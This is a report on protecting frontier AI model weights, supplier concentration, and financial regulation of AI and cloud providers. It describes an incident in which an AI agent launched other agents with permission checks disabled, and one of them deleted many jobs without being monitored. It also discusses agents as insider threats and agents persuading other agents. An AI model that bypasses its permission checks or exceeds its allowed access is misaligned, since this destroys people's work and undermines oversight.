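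Anthropic itself had conceded in its August risk report that sophisticated insiders were outside the scope of its defences, as were state attackers using previously unknown combinations of software flaws. It said no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers. SL3 is meant to cover insider threats, so excluding sophisticated insiders is consistent with placing Anthropic slightly below that level. The evidence about OpenAI is weaker because it comes mainly from Rosen and the unnamed sources.

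Anthropic calls its current protections AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Despite the similar name, this is a different scale from RAND's, so a company can meet its own ASL-3 standard without reaching RAND's SL3.

Reaching a higher level of security would slow the labs down. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports Rosen's view that labs would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see. A researcher who now tests an idea in an afternoon might have to wait for someone to approve access. A lab that accepts such delays alone may fall behind its competitors, which gives each lab a reason to wait for the others.

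Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise with the labs. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs could do much more and "should frankly be required to". *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the labs have already begun recruiting from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies. Hiring experienced staff should help, but it doesn't by itself isolate a network or remove a weak supplier.

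### Fewer copies or more reliable service

RAND advises labs to keep all copies of their weights on a small number of closely controlled and monitored systems, and to give fewer people access to the weights. Most employees can still use the model through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights, because they only need to send it requests and read its answers.

A lab that offers its model through several clouds can reach more customers and keep serving them when one cloud fails. But this also puts copies of the weights in more places, because each group of machines that answers requests has to load the full set. Amazon's cloud holds copies of Claude for its Bedrock service, and Anthropic also rents computers from SpaceX, a competitor.

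The risk of model weights being stolen depends more on how many separately run sites hold them than on how many copies exist. A hundred copies in one data centre, behind the same guards and access rules, are close to a single target. A copy in a second company's data centre adds another set of administrators, suppliers and buildings that a thief could exploit, and the thief needs to breach only the weakest site. Anthropic's August report gives this as one reason theft will become harder to prevent. The company expects to use new computing capacity from more providers, and their security is uneven.

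Keeping the weights in fewer places makes outages worse, because customers have fewer alternatives when one place fails. But the outages of 2025 and 2026 mostly ended within about a day, whereas a theft is permanent. For a model that would be dangerous if stolen, a lab should probably keep the weights in fewer places and accept some extra downtime.

A lab need not make the same choice for every model. It could offer an older, weaker model through many clouds and keep its most capable one in a few well-defended data centres. Customers could then switch to the older model during an outage, if they had tested that it could do their work. Unreleased models don't have to serve the public, so the lab has the least reason to keep copies of them in many places, even though they may be its most valuable.

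Confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted from the company that owns the machines, could make extra locations safer. But its known weaknesses include attacks by people with physical access to a server, so labs still need to choose data centres carefully.

### Limits on outgoing data

RAND researchers expected unauthorised copying of frontier models to be easier to notice or prevent because the weights can take up terabytes. Labs and inference providers can therefore limit outgoing traffic.

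In a May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic listed egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave its systems, among its new security measures. They work best with monitoring, because a slow transfer gives staff more time to notice a theft of model weights and a fast one stands out from ordinary traffic.

The same report described two-party authorisation, which means no single employee can approve access to the weights. By August 2026 Anthropic listed ten controls, which also included hardware security keys, a list of programs allowed to run, and hourly logins for people with powerful cloud accounts. It divided its network into separate parts and blocked sensitive operations from unapproved locations.

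Outsiders can't tell how well these controls work. The public version of the August report leaves out caveats about six of the ten without naming the six, so the limits on outgoing data could be among them. Anthropic has a good reason for this, since a list of exceptions would help attackers. But customers and legislators then have to trust the company's judgement about its own defences.

These measures cover only some of RAND's nine categories. A limit on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, and two-party approval fails if an attacker controls both people's accounts, as happened at LiteLLM in October.

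Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists weight security among the measures that can block harmful actions by the company's own AI models. An AI agent working inside a lab is a new kind of insider. It may have the same access as an employee but no fear of losing a job, and a lab may run thousands of them at once.

### Access to Claude Mythos

In April 2026 an outsider alerted Anthropic to unauthorised use of its models. A few contractors at data-labelling companies that help prepare its training data had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key. Their access included Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

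The contractors did not reach the weights, customer data or Anthropic's core networks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it because the contractors were still sending their requests to Anthropic's model. A thief with the weights could have kept using the model.

The incident was still more serious than a customer using a stolen key, because the contractors had access without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic also discovered the misuse only after an outsider's tip, which suggests that its own monitoring might have missed it for longer.

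That month Fortune (2026) reported that members of a Discord forum had gained unauthorised access to Mythos. This may have been the same incident. One person interviewed for the article argued that if a random forum could get in, China must have done so already. A state probably has more skill than a group of hobbyists, but this doesn't show that China tried or succeeded.

AInauten's *China may have accessed Mythos* summarises a later report by the news site Semafor, which claimed that US export limits on Anthropic's models arose partly from fears that a group linked to China had used Mythos. Nobody has confirmed the claim, and Anthropic said that China had not come up in its talks with the government about the limits. Even if the group did use Mythos, it would not necessarily have had the model's weights.

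### Other near misses

In May 2026 a compromise of TanStack, a family of open-source tools for building web applications, reached OpenAI. Like the LiteLLM compromises, it shows that a lab's security depends partly on software the lab didn't write.

In October the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the intrusion did not expose model weights, source code or conversations with Claude. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its programme for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

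This is some evidence that Anthropic keeps its weights apart from its office systems. It doesn't show how well Anthropic defends the weights, because Cathedral only needed to reach the business systems to make its point. Salary records and internal messages could also help a spy decide which employees to approach, and human intelligence is one of RAND's nine categories.

Also in October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed weights. The engineer later pleaded not guilty.

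A hidden recorder would be of little use for stealing model weights, which are terabytes of numbers, but it could capture what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. A lab can keep weights on a few secured servers, but its insights are also in documents, messages and employees' heads, and a short conversation can reveal one. The experts in their study thought that even attackers with few resources could often get such knowledge through people. In a similar loss in 2023, a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology.

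Anthropic's August report described a less publicised failure inside the company. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover any of the agents, so the company discovered them only because of the deletion. It thinks that agent made a mistake while trying to delete its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

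Nothing in the blog's account of this case suggests that an agent copied weights. But copying would be harder to notice than the deletion of people's work, because it leaves the original in place. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks, though its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee and every use of sensitive clusters.

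No one has publicly confirmed that weights were taken in any of these incidents. This is limited reassurance, because a government that had stolen a model would want to keep using it quietly, and the lab might never find out.

RAND counted one, and possibly two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the best at the time. It cited a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral that leaked in January 2024. Meta had shared its model with outside researchers and Mistral had shared its model with an early customer, so nobody needed to break into either developer's systems. These leaks support RAND's advice to limit who has copies, though the models were far less capable than those of late 2026.

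### Distillation

A competitor can also get some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Many developers distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that secretly distil a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use.

According to Just Security, three leading US developers disclosed such campaigns in February 2026. OpenAI told a US congressional committee that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had found ways around its access restrictions. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so many accounts could have looked like those of ordinary busy customers.

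In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to distill US models on a large scale. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. These accusations come from competitors and a government that wants to protect its industry, but Anthropic's account and exchange counts are specific enough to take seriously.

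The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that distillation gets around the defences US companies have built to protect their weights. A lab with perfect weight security would still have to send answers to its customers, and a competitor could use those answers to train its own model.

Labs can make their models' answers less useful for training other models. By default, Anthropic shows customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. For Fable 5, it also had a smaller model paraphrase much of the text that Fable wrote between uses of outside tools. To test these measures, Anthropic trained other models on the resulting transcripts. These improved the models' coding and hacking abilities clearly less than before, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the protection as "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to bypass it.

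Distilling a model, by training another model on its answers, yields much less than stealing its weights. The distiller needs a reasonably good model to start from and the computing power to train it, and the resulting imitation may be weaker than the original. The distiller sees only answers that have passed the lab's safeguards, while a thief gets whatever abilities those safeguards were hiding. The lab can close a distiller's accounts, although it can't take back the answers already collected.

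Distillation has probably helped competitors more than weight theft has so far, since labs have documented large-scale distillation and nobody has confirmed a recent theft. But one successful theft could do more harm than years of distillation if the stolen model had dangerous abilities that its developer had kept from the public.

Blocking distillation may also make theft more attractive. Anthropic warned in its August report that stricter customer checks and better defences against distillation make it harder to get a model's abilities without stealing its weights. A lab that improves these defences should therefore strengthen its weight security too, or a determined competitor may switch from distillation to theft.

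### Whether open models make theft less important

Some people doubt that stealing weights would change much, because anyone can download open models that are only months behind. FT中文网's *China's own Mythos is coming*, an opinion article from spring 2026, put China's best models about seven months behind the leading American ones, or slightly more. In August 2026, the blog commentary on Anthropic's risk report called GLM 5.3, an open Chinese model, as capable as Mythos 5.

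Others think the gap is harder to close. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, argued that China lacked the advanced chips and data for a competitive frontier model. The article also noted that researchers could already find many of the same flaws as Mythos without using it. If so, a thief who stole the best model would gain less hacking ability than its reputation suggests.

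The sceptics are right that the danger of a theft should be measured against what the thief could have downloaded for free. An open model has no developer watching its users, and they can remove its safeguards just as a thief could with a stolen model. Stealing a commercial model no better than the best open one would therefore add almost nothing to the danger, though it might still hurt the developer's business.

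A seven-month lead can be worth protecting. Anthropic first gave Mythos to selected American technology companies so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. A thief who took the weights in the first week would have removed most of that head start, but by the eighth month the theft might have gained very little. A lab's security therefore matters more when a model is new, and most before its release, when nobody outside the lab has begun to prepare for what it can do.

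The argument from open models also depends on the gap staying small. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that AI systems are moving towards improving themselves. If a lab's internal models made its research much faster, a lead of a few months could mean a much larger difference in ability. Stealing such a model could also let a competitor speed up its own research. Open models would then be a poor substitute for the stolen one, and the labs would need SL4 or SL5 much sooner than if progress stayed steady. Some of the work needed to reach those levels, such as securing buildings and vetting suppliers, takes years, so a lab that waits until its lead has clearly grown will probably have started too late.

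## Rules for suppliers that many firms depend on

Customers can rarely check how well an AI supplier protects itself, and even a large bank may not be able to make it improve. Financial regulators in the UK and the EU can now supervise some shared suppliers directly. By early December 2026 they were supervising the largest cloud companies, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Separate laws in the EU and California require developers of the most powerful models to address the security of their weights. In practice, a small supplier such as LiteLLM isn't covered by any of these rules.

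### Why supervising each bank separately is not enough

British banks already have to plan for a supplier's failure. Shelby explains that a bank must identify its important services, decide how much disruption to each one is tolerable, and show that it can stay within that limit in a severe but plausible crisis. If an AI model supports one of these services, the bank has to include the model in its plans.

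The financial system can be in danger even if every bank has a sensible plan. Suppose that 20 banks use the same AI model to check payments for fraud, and each plans to get through a day without it by holding large payments until staff have checked them. If one bank loses the model, its plan works because the other 19 keep paying it. But if all 20 lose the model at once, each will be waiting for money that the others are holding, and some may run short of cash for their own payments.

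The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2024), the main guidance for supervised suppliers, uses the term "financial contagion" for a technical failure that leads to financial instability, and describes a loss of confidence as the most likely route. Staff can process some payments by hand, but confidence is hard to restore. Customers might even withdraw money from a bank that is working normally, fearing that it could suffer the same failure.

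The guidance also gives the example of many firms relying on one supplier's AI model. These firms may start to make similar trades at the same time, and they may all make the same mistakes if the model's performance worsens.

A bank may also lack the information to manage these risks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that suppliers may keep a weakness secret for commercial reasons or not know about it themselves. Other risks appear only when a bank combines products from several suppliers. The paper proposes keeping the bank primarily responsible but giving suppliers duties that match their knowledge and control. Microsoft funded the research, though the proposal would put more responsibility on companies like Microsoft.

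### How the UK designates a supplier

The UK's approach is to supervise a few "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Parliament created the regime in 2023, and the rules took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The FCA shares supervision with the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank.

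Only the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party, though the regulators usually recommend one first. According to the Bank of England's *The Regulators’ approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024), the regulators consider how many firms use the supplier, how important those firms are, and what the services support. They also consider whether customers could switch in time, whether the alternatives have enough capacity, and whether the supplier has direct access to firms' data.

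HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) describes a designation process of about six months. The supplier usually gets three months to respond to the proposal, and the Treasury expects to decide within another three. Parliament does not debate or approve the decision.

The first designations of suppliers as critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names the four companies as Microsoft Ireland Operations, Google Cloud EMEA, Amazon Web Services EMEA and Oracle Corporation UK. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November. These five mostly supply software, data or payment services to financial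 firms.

The UK had designated nine companies by early December, including the three largest cloud providers, but no company whose main business is developing AI models. Google develops frontier models and sells them through its cloud, and Amazon sells Claude through its Bedrock service. The government's announcements named the companies but not the supervised services, so outsiders can't tell whether these AI products are covered.

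The Bank of England began monitoring this kind of risk in 2017, and the first designation came nine years later. AI suppliers could become essential to banks much faster. The regulators do watch for suppliers that might qualify later, and they can ask a designated company about a service that is not yet systemic but is spreading quickly.

### What a designated supplier has to do

A designated supplier must manage risks in its supply chain, map the people and technology behind each systemic service, and prepare for incidents. It must also plan how to end a service in an orderly way, so that customers can recover their data and move elsewhere.

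Within three months of being designated, a supplier must send the regulators an assessment of how well it meets the rules, and another every year after that. The Bank of England asks suppliers to be open about their weaknesses and to avoid an "excessive 'good news culture'". The supplier has 12 months to carry out its first tests of severe disruption and to rehearse its response to an incident with a sample of its customers.

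The tests assume that something has already failed. A supplier might test the loss of an essential subcontractor, then repeat the test as if the loss happened on a public holiday or during a major upgrade. This could help suppliers prepare for a fault like the one at AWS in October 2025, when engineers had no established procedure for restarting the system that launches servers. Suppliers choose most of the scenarios, but the regulators can require others.

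After a serious incident, the supplier has to report in stages to the regulators and affected firms. The definition of disruption includes a service that keeps running but does not perform as intended, so the silent degradation that Shelby describes could be reportable if someone notices it. Serious harm to customers' data also counts, so a theft like the one from Drift could be reportable if it happened to a designated supplier.

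It is too early to judge whether the regime works. The four cloud companies' first assessments were due by 13 October 2026, but the companies have until July 2027 to complete their first tests. Google's London data centre lost power in October and Microsoft's Exchange Online failed in November, but the regulators had supervised both companies for only a few months and may not supervise email.

### What the UK regulators cannot do

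The regulators have authority over a supplier's services to financial firms, wherever the supplier provides them from. They can demand information, investigate, order the supplier to do something or stop doing it, and criticise it publicly. They can't use this regime to make a cloud company protect hospitals or shops, although those customers may benefit if the company improves a system that all its customers share.

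Regulators also can't fine a supplier under the regime. Their most severe sanction is to restrict or ban its services to financial firms. Using that sanction against a cloud provider that thousands of firms depend on could cause the disruption regulators are trying to prevent, so a large supplier might doubt that they would use it. An order to fix a specific weakness is a more believable threat.

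The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* explains that designation as a critical third party is not the same as authorisation, the kind of licence a bank holds. Banks still have to choose suppliers carefully and plan for those suppliers failing.

### The EU's list of critical suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and combines rules for financial firms with supervision of their most important technology suppliers. The European authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets jointly chose the suppliers on the first list, which Katten's *ESAs Publish List of Critical ICT Third Party Service Providers* dates to 18 November 2025. The UK made its first designations eight months later.

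The list has 19 companies. According to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*, it includes the European arms of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Bloomberg, IBM and the telecoms company Orange. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral are not on it. Several of the listed companies develop AI models, but they are listed as suppliers of technology services in general.

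Once listed, the 19 companies came under direct supervision. One of the three authorities leads the supervision of each company and can request documents, inspect its premises and recommend changes. A company may reject a recommendation if it explains why. As a last resort, national regulators can then make financial firms suspend their use of the company's service, which would be as disruptive as the UK's ban.

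Unlike the UK regulators, the EU authorities can impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to provide information or allow an inspection. The limit is 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion a year, that would be:

$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000{,}000}{365} \times 0.01 \approx 2{,}700{,}000$$

The company would pay up to €2.7 million a day, or about €500 million over six months. This gives even a very large supplier a reason to cooperate with inspectors, though the penalty doesn't apply to outages.

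Both regimes may affect model developers indirectly. Suppose a bank uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock and the regulators treat Bedrock as a systemic service. Amazon would have to manage the risk that Anthropic fails, because Anthropic would be an essential part of its supply chain. If the bank bought the same model directly from Anthropic, regulators would not supervise Anthropic under either regime, and only the bank's own duties would apply.

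### Warnings about AI concentration

Financial authorities have warned for several years that AI could create the same problem as the cloud. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that dependence on a few suppliers of models and infrastructure could put the whole financial system at risk. According to Shelby, the international Financial Stability Board reached similar conclusions. In December 2025 an advisory committee of the European Systemic Risk Board listed supplier concentration and the use of similar models among the features of AI that could make a financial crisis worse.

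These are reasoned warnings about what could happen, and none describes a financial crisis that an AI supplier has already caused. There is stronger evidence on how widely firms use AI. In a Bank of England and FCA survey published in November 2024, about three-quarters of financial firms were already using it. About a sixth of uses involved large language models or similar general-purpose models. Most uses involved some automated decisions, but few were fully autonomous.

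The survey's adoption figures don't measure how many firms would be unable to provide an important service if one model failed. A bank that uses a chatbot to summarise meetings counts as an AI user, but could manage without it for weeks. To measure this dependence, regulators need to know which supplier supports each important service and how quickly the firm could replace that supplier. They have been planning to collect more of this information from firms, which would help them decide whether to designate an AI developer.

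The evidence of danger is stronger for shared cloud providers than for AI developers, because cloud outages have already disrupted several banks at once. The case for supervising AI developers the same way depends partly on the prediction that banks will need models as much as they now need the cloud.

In May 2026 the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury also issued a joint statement warning of attacks by criminals using frontier AI. Supervising model developers might make their services more reliable for banks, but it would do little to stop a criminal using an open model, so banks also need to fix their own software flaws quickly.

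### Legal duties to protect model weights

Designation is mainly meant to keep services running. The EU's AI Act deals more directly with theft, requiring developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical equipment that holds it. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations.

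A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers one way to show that they comply. Signatories must define which attackers their security is meant to stop, and must include insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. This minimum is close to RAND's SL3. Anthropic signed the code but conceded in August 2026 that its defences did not cover sophisticated insiders, so the EU may have to decide how skilled an insider signatories must defend against.

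The code exempts a model from these security measures if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in another way that it does. Signatories send the EU's AI Office their safety plans and a report on each covered model, and should report a theft of weights within five days. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to request more information, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

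California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, ten times the EU threshold, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering. The law sets no minimum level of security, but a developer that breaks its published commitments or makes false statements about them can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

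SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, so the state may learn of a problem only from the company, a journalist or an employee. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers. It also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. If a lab discovered that a foreign government had copied its best model, but no one had been hurt, this part of the law wouldn't require it to tell California. The EU's five-day rule is more useful here, because the authorities need to know about a theft before anyone is hurt.

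### Suppliers outside the rules

A widely used supplier such as LiteLLM can escape all of these rules. It doesn't train frontier models, so the laws on weights don't apply. To designate it, the Treasury would have to conclude that its failure could threaten the UK financial system, which is unlikely if its users are spread across many industries. The regulators also rely largely on information from financial firms to find potential critical suppliers, and a bank might not mention a free package that its engineers downloaded, or might not know about one that came with another tool.

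The UK rules could still cover some uses of LiteLLM. If a designated cloud company used LiteLLM to run a systemic service, it would have to manage the risk as part of its supply chain. But that duty wouldn't protect a bank that installed LiteLLM itself.

Some larger suppliers are missing too. Cloudflare is on neither list, although its failure in November 2025 disrupted ChatGPT and other services. A-Team Insight's *DORA CTPP List Published, But Who's Missing?* notes that some of the most disruptive recent incidents in finance involved suppliers that the EU had not listed. The laws on weights have a similar gap. They apply to the developers of frontier models and place no equivalent duty on an inference provider that holds hundreds of customers' private models.

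Outside finance, the UK relies heavily on voluntary cooperation from AI developers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The ten gaps it lists include the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of any legal power to demand access to models.

The government has proposed to close part of this gap. It tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the new clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.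 The clause's effect would depend largely on detailed rules that the government plans to write after consulting the industry.

### Whether to designate more suppliers

Supporters of wider designation can point out that a bank sees only its own contracts, while a regulator can see that 50 banks have chosen the same backup. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, warns in International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* that when thousands of firms share a provider, "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system". In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the government to designate the critical AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The government has since designated the main cloud providers but no specialist AI developer.

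One objection to these rules is their cost. Sims reports in *UK financial regulators refine resilience rules for critical third parties* that suppliers wanted to keep the cost of complying low, while financial firms wanted more accountability and information. If the tests and reports needed five full-time employees, a cloud company with 50,000 staff would hardly notice, but a start-up with ten would have to assign half its staff to the work and might neglect the security work that the rules were meant to encourage.

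Banks might also come to prefer designated companies, which would make it harder for smaller competitors to win their business and increase dependence on the largest suppliers. The UK's rules on ending a service counter this by discouraging suppliers from making it hard to leave. Concentration isn't always harmful, since a large cloud may be more reliable than the servers a small bank would run itself.

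Banks might also mistake designation for a mark of quality. Rachel Blake, the responsible minister, warned MPs in July 2026 that designation implies no judgement on a supplier's "quality, security or reliability", according to Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). A bank that relaxed its own checks because its supplier was designated could become less safe.

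These objections are weaker for a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, which can afford to comply and already has a large share of the market. The Treasury should designate such a developer once several major banks depend on its models for services they could not quickly provide another way. Regulators should start collecting the evidence now, since the designation process alone takes about six months.

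Designation would probably do more harm than good for small open-source suppliers. The banks and cloud companies that use their software could instead pay for security reviews and specify the exact version of each package they install. They could also keep a list of the packages they run, so they know within hours whether a malicious release has reached them.

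## What formal models say about shared dependence

Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of failing in any given year. On average, ten will fail each year whether the causes are independent or shared, but a shared cause makes the worst years much worse. With independent causes, more than 25 firms fail in only about one year in 60,000. With one fully shared cause, such as a supplier that all of them need, no firms fail in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 fail in the other year.

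This matters because a failure often does more damage when others happen at the same time. Suppose that total damage grows with the square of the number of failures. The average damage per year is then the variance plus the square of the mean for independent causes, or a 1% chance of 1,000 squared for the shared one:

$$9.9 + 10^2 \approx 110 \qquad\qquad 0.01 \times 1{,}000^2 = 10{,}000$$

Most firms can fail for a mixture of reasons. If only a tenth of each firm's risk comes from the shared supplier, all 1,000 firms fail together about once in 1,000 years. If their failures were independent, this would practically never happen.

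### Harm from one AI agent

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) develops this idea into a mathematical theory of AI agents that depend on the same model. Nagaraj and Lee are Federal Reserve economists, but they don't write on the Fed's behalf, and they call the work preliminary. They chose their numbers to illustrate the mathematics, so the dollar figures are not forecasts for any real bank or AI system.

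The analysis starts with a single agent and uses a formula from banking. A bank estimates its expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance of default, the share it would lose and the amount owed. For an agent, the equivalents are the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its blast radius.

Suppose that the travel company's agent takes 20 steps between human checks, with a 0.1% chance of a harmful action at each step. Such an action would cost each affected customer $500, but the company can usually reverse 60% of the loss. The action could reach 1,000 customers. The expected harm in dollars is:

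$$\left(1 - 0.999^{20}\right) \times 500 \times (1 - 0.6) \times 1{,}000 \approx 4{,}000$$

Multiplying the average likelihood, irreversibility and reach of harmful actions can badly understate the average loss, because one attack may raise all three at once. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, attacks affected 3% of the agent's sessions. The average loss was $1,775 per session, but multiplying the three averages gave $838. Attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

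### Why more customers don't dilute a common shock

When many firms run agents on one model, each firm has some losses from a common shock, such as a bad update to the model, and some that are independent of other firms' losses. Theorem 2.4 in the monograph concerns the average loss per firm in the worst years, for example the worst 1%. As the number of firms grows, the independent losses average out, but the losses from the common shock remain.

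Here is an invented example. A model has a 0.5% chance each year of a failure that costs every user $1 million, and each firm also loses an average of $10,000 a year for unrelated reasons. The overall average is $15,000 per firm. But the shared failure happens in half of the worst 1% of years, so the average loss in those years is:

$$0.5 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 10{,}000 = 510{,}000$$

Once there are very many firms, adding more does not change this figure. If each firm's model failed independently, the figure would fall towards $15,000.

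The theorem assumes that the shock is equally likely and equally costly however many firms use the model, and that the other losses are independent and not so extreme that averaging stops working. Using different models can still reduce the risk of everyone failing together. If half the firms moved to a second, independent model with the same failure rate, the chance of that happening would drop from one year in 200 to one in 40,000.

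The average loss in the worst 1% of years would still be $510,000, because two failures that each hit half the firms do as much expected damage as one that hits them all, and all of that damage still falls within those years. A regulator who looked only at this average would miss the benefit of a second model.

Nagaraj and Lee prove that agents with no model in common can still have bad years together if they all copy their peers more during a crisis, though they describe that behaviour as a conjecture. In an experiment they cite, language models without special instructions copied others less than people did, following their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for people. Nobody had tested whether stress changes this.

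### When failures spread from firm to firm

A failure can also pass between firms, as when a thief uses credentials stolen from one company to enter another. In Theorem 2.7, the size of an outbreak depends on the average number of connections per firm multiplied by the chance that a failure crosses each connection. Outbreaks stay small when this product is below one but can reach a large share of the network when it is above one.

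Suppose that each firm connects to ten others. If trouble has an 8% chance of crossing each connection, the product is 0.8, and one initial failure leads to about five in total on average. At 15%, the product is 1.5, and an outbreak that takes hold reaches a share of firms, S, that satisfies:

$$S = 1 - e^{-1.5S}$$

Less than doubling the risk per connection turns a local problem into one that affects about 58% of firms. Dividing the network into eight isolated groups would limit an outbreak that starts in one place to about 7% of firms, but an attacker who broke into several groups at once could do more damage.

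The theorem applies to a very large network with random connections, an equal chance of transmission across each one and a first failure at a random firm. AI supply chains have hubs instead. Suppose 999 firms each connect only to the same supplier. The average number of connections is about two, and multiplying that by a 30% chance of transmission gives 0.6. By the formula, an outbreak should stop after two or three firms. But three times in ten, a failure at one customer reaches the supplier, which then passes it to about 300 others. The threshold is a poor test of safety for services like Drift, whose customers were connected mainly through their supplier.

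AI agents add another route, because a compromised agent may persuade another agent to cause harm without hacking it. Nagaraj and Lee add the two routes together, assuming that a persuaded agent spreads trouble as readily as a hacked one. If the product is 0.8 for break-ins and 0.4 for persuasion, the total is 1.2, which is above the threshold of one. An auditor who checked only the technical connections would wrongly conclude that the network was below the threshold.

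### Why a shared supplier attracts attackers

Thieves choose their targets, and a supplier with many customers is a bigger prize. Theorem 5.8 compares an attack on a shared supplier, whose payoff grows with every customer, with an attack on a single firm. The attacker prefers the supplier once it has more than this many customers:

$$\frac{\text{extra cost and risk of attacking the supplier} + \text{gain from the single firm}}{\text{gain per customer of the supplier}}$$

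Suppose that attacking the supplier costs $2 million, carries a risk of punishment that the attacker counts as another $3 million, and brings in $10,000 per customer. Attacking a single firm costs $50,000 and brings in $150,000. The attacker then prefers the supplier once it has more than 510 customers. If better defences raised the cost of attacking the supplier to $4 million, the threshold would rise to 710. With the original defences, a government that valued the damage ten times as highly and feared no punishment would prefer the supplier once it had 35 customers.

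In Corollary 5.10, the attacker also chooses how much effort to make. Doubling the number of customers a breach would affect justifies twice the effort, which doubles the chance of success. If a supplier with 100 customers has a 0.1% chance of a breach each year, the expected number of customers affected is 0.1 a year. With 200 customers, the chance rises to 0.2% and the expected number to 0.4. Each new customer slightly raises the risk to the existing ones, until a breach is certain.

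Both results assume a rational attacker who knows how the supplier's systems work. More importantly, they assume that attacking the supplier doesn't get harder as the supplier grows. If the supplier spent enough of its new revenue on security to double an attacker's costs each time its number of customers doubled, the chance of a breach would stay the same. A free package like LiteLLM can gain millions of downloads without gaining revenue, so this second assumption is more realistic for such a package than for a large cloud company.

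Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should supervise shared model providers directly and impose a charge that rises with concentration. They also argue that firms left to themselves will spend too little on prevention, because part of the benefit goes to other firms they might otherwise have infected.

### Whether monitoring can replace prevention

The monograph's strongest conclusion is that monitoring cannot replace prevention when harm is irreversible. Prevention here means removing a dangerous ability, for example by never giving a coding agent the password to a live database.

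In the single-agent model, an irreversible action costs at least $50,000, and under the worst attack considered it happens in about 0.59% of sessions. The average loss in the worst 1% of sessions is therefore at least:

$$50{,}000 \times \frac{0.0059}{0.01} = 29{,}500$$

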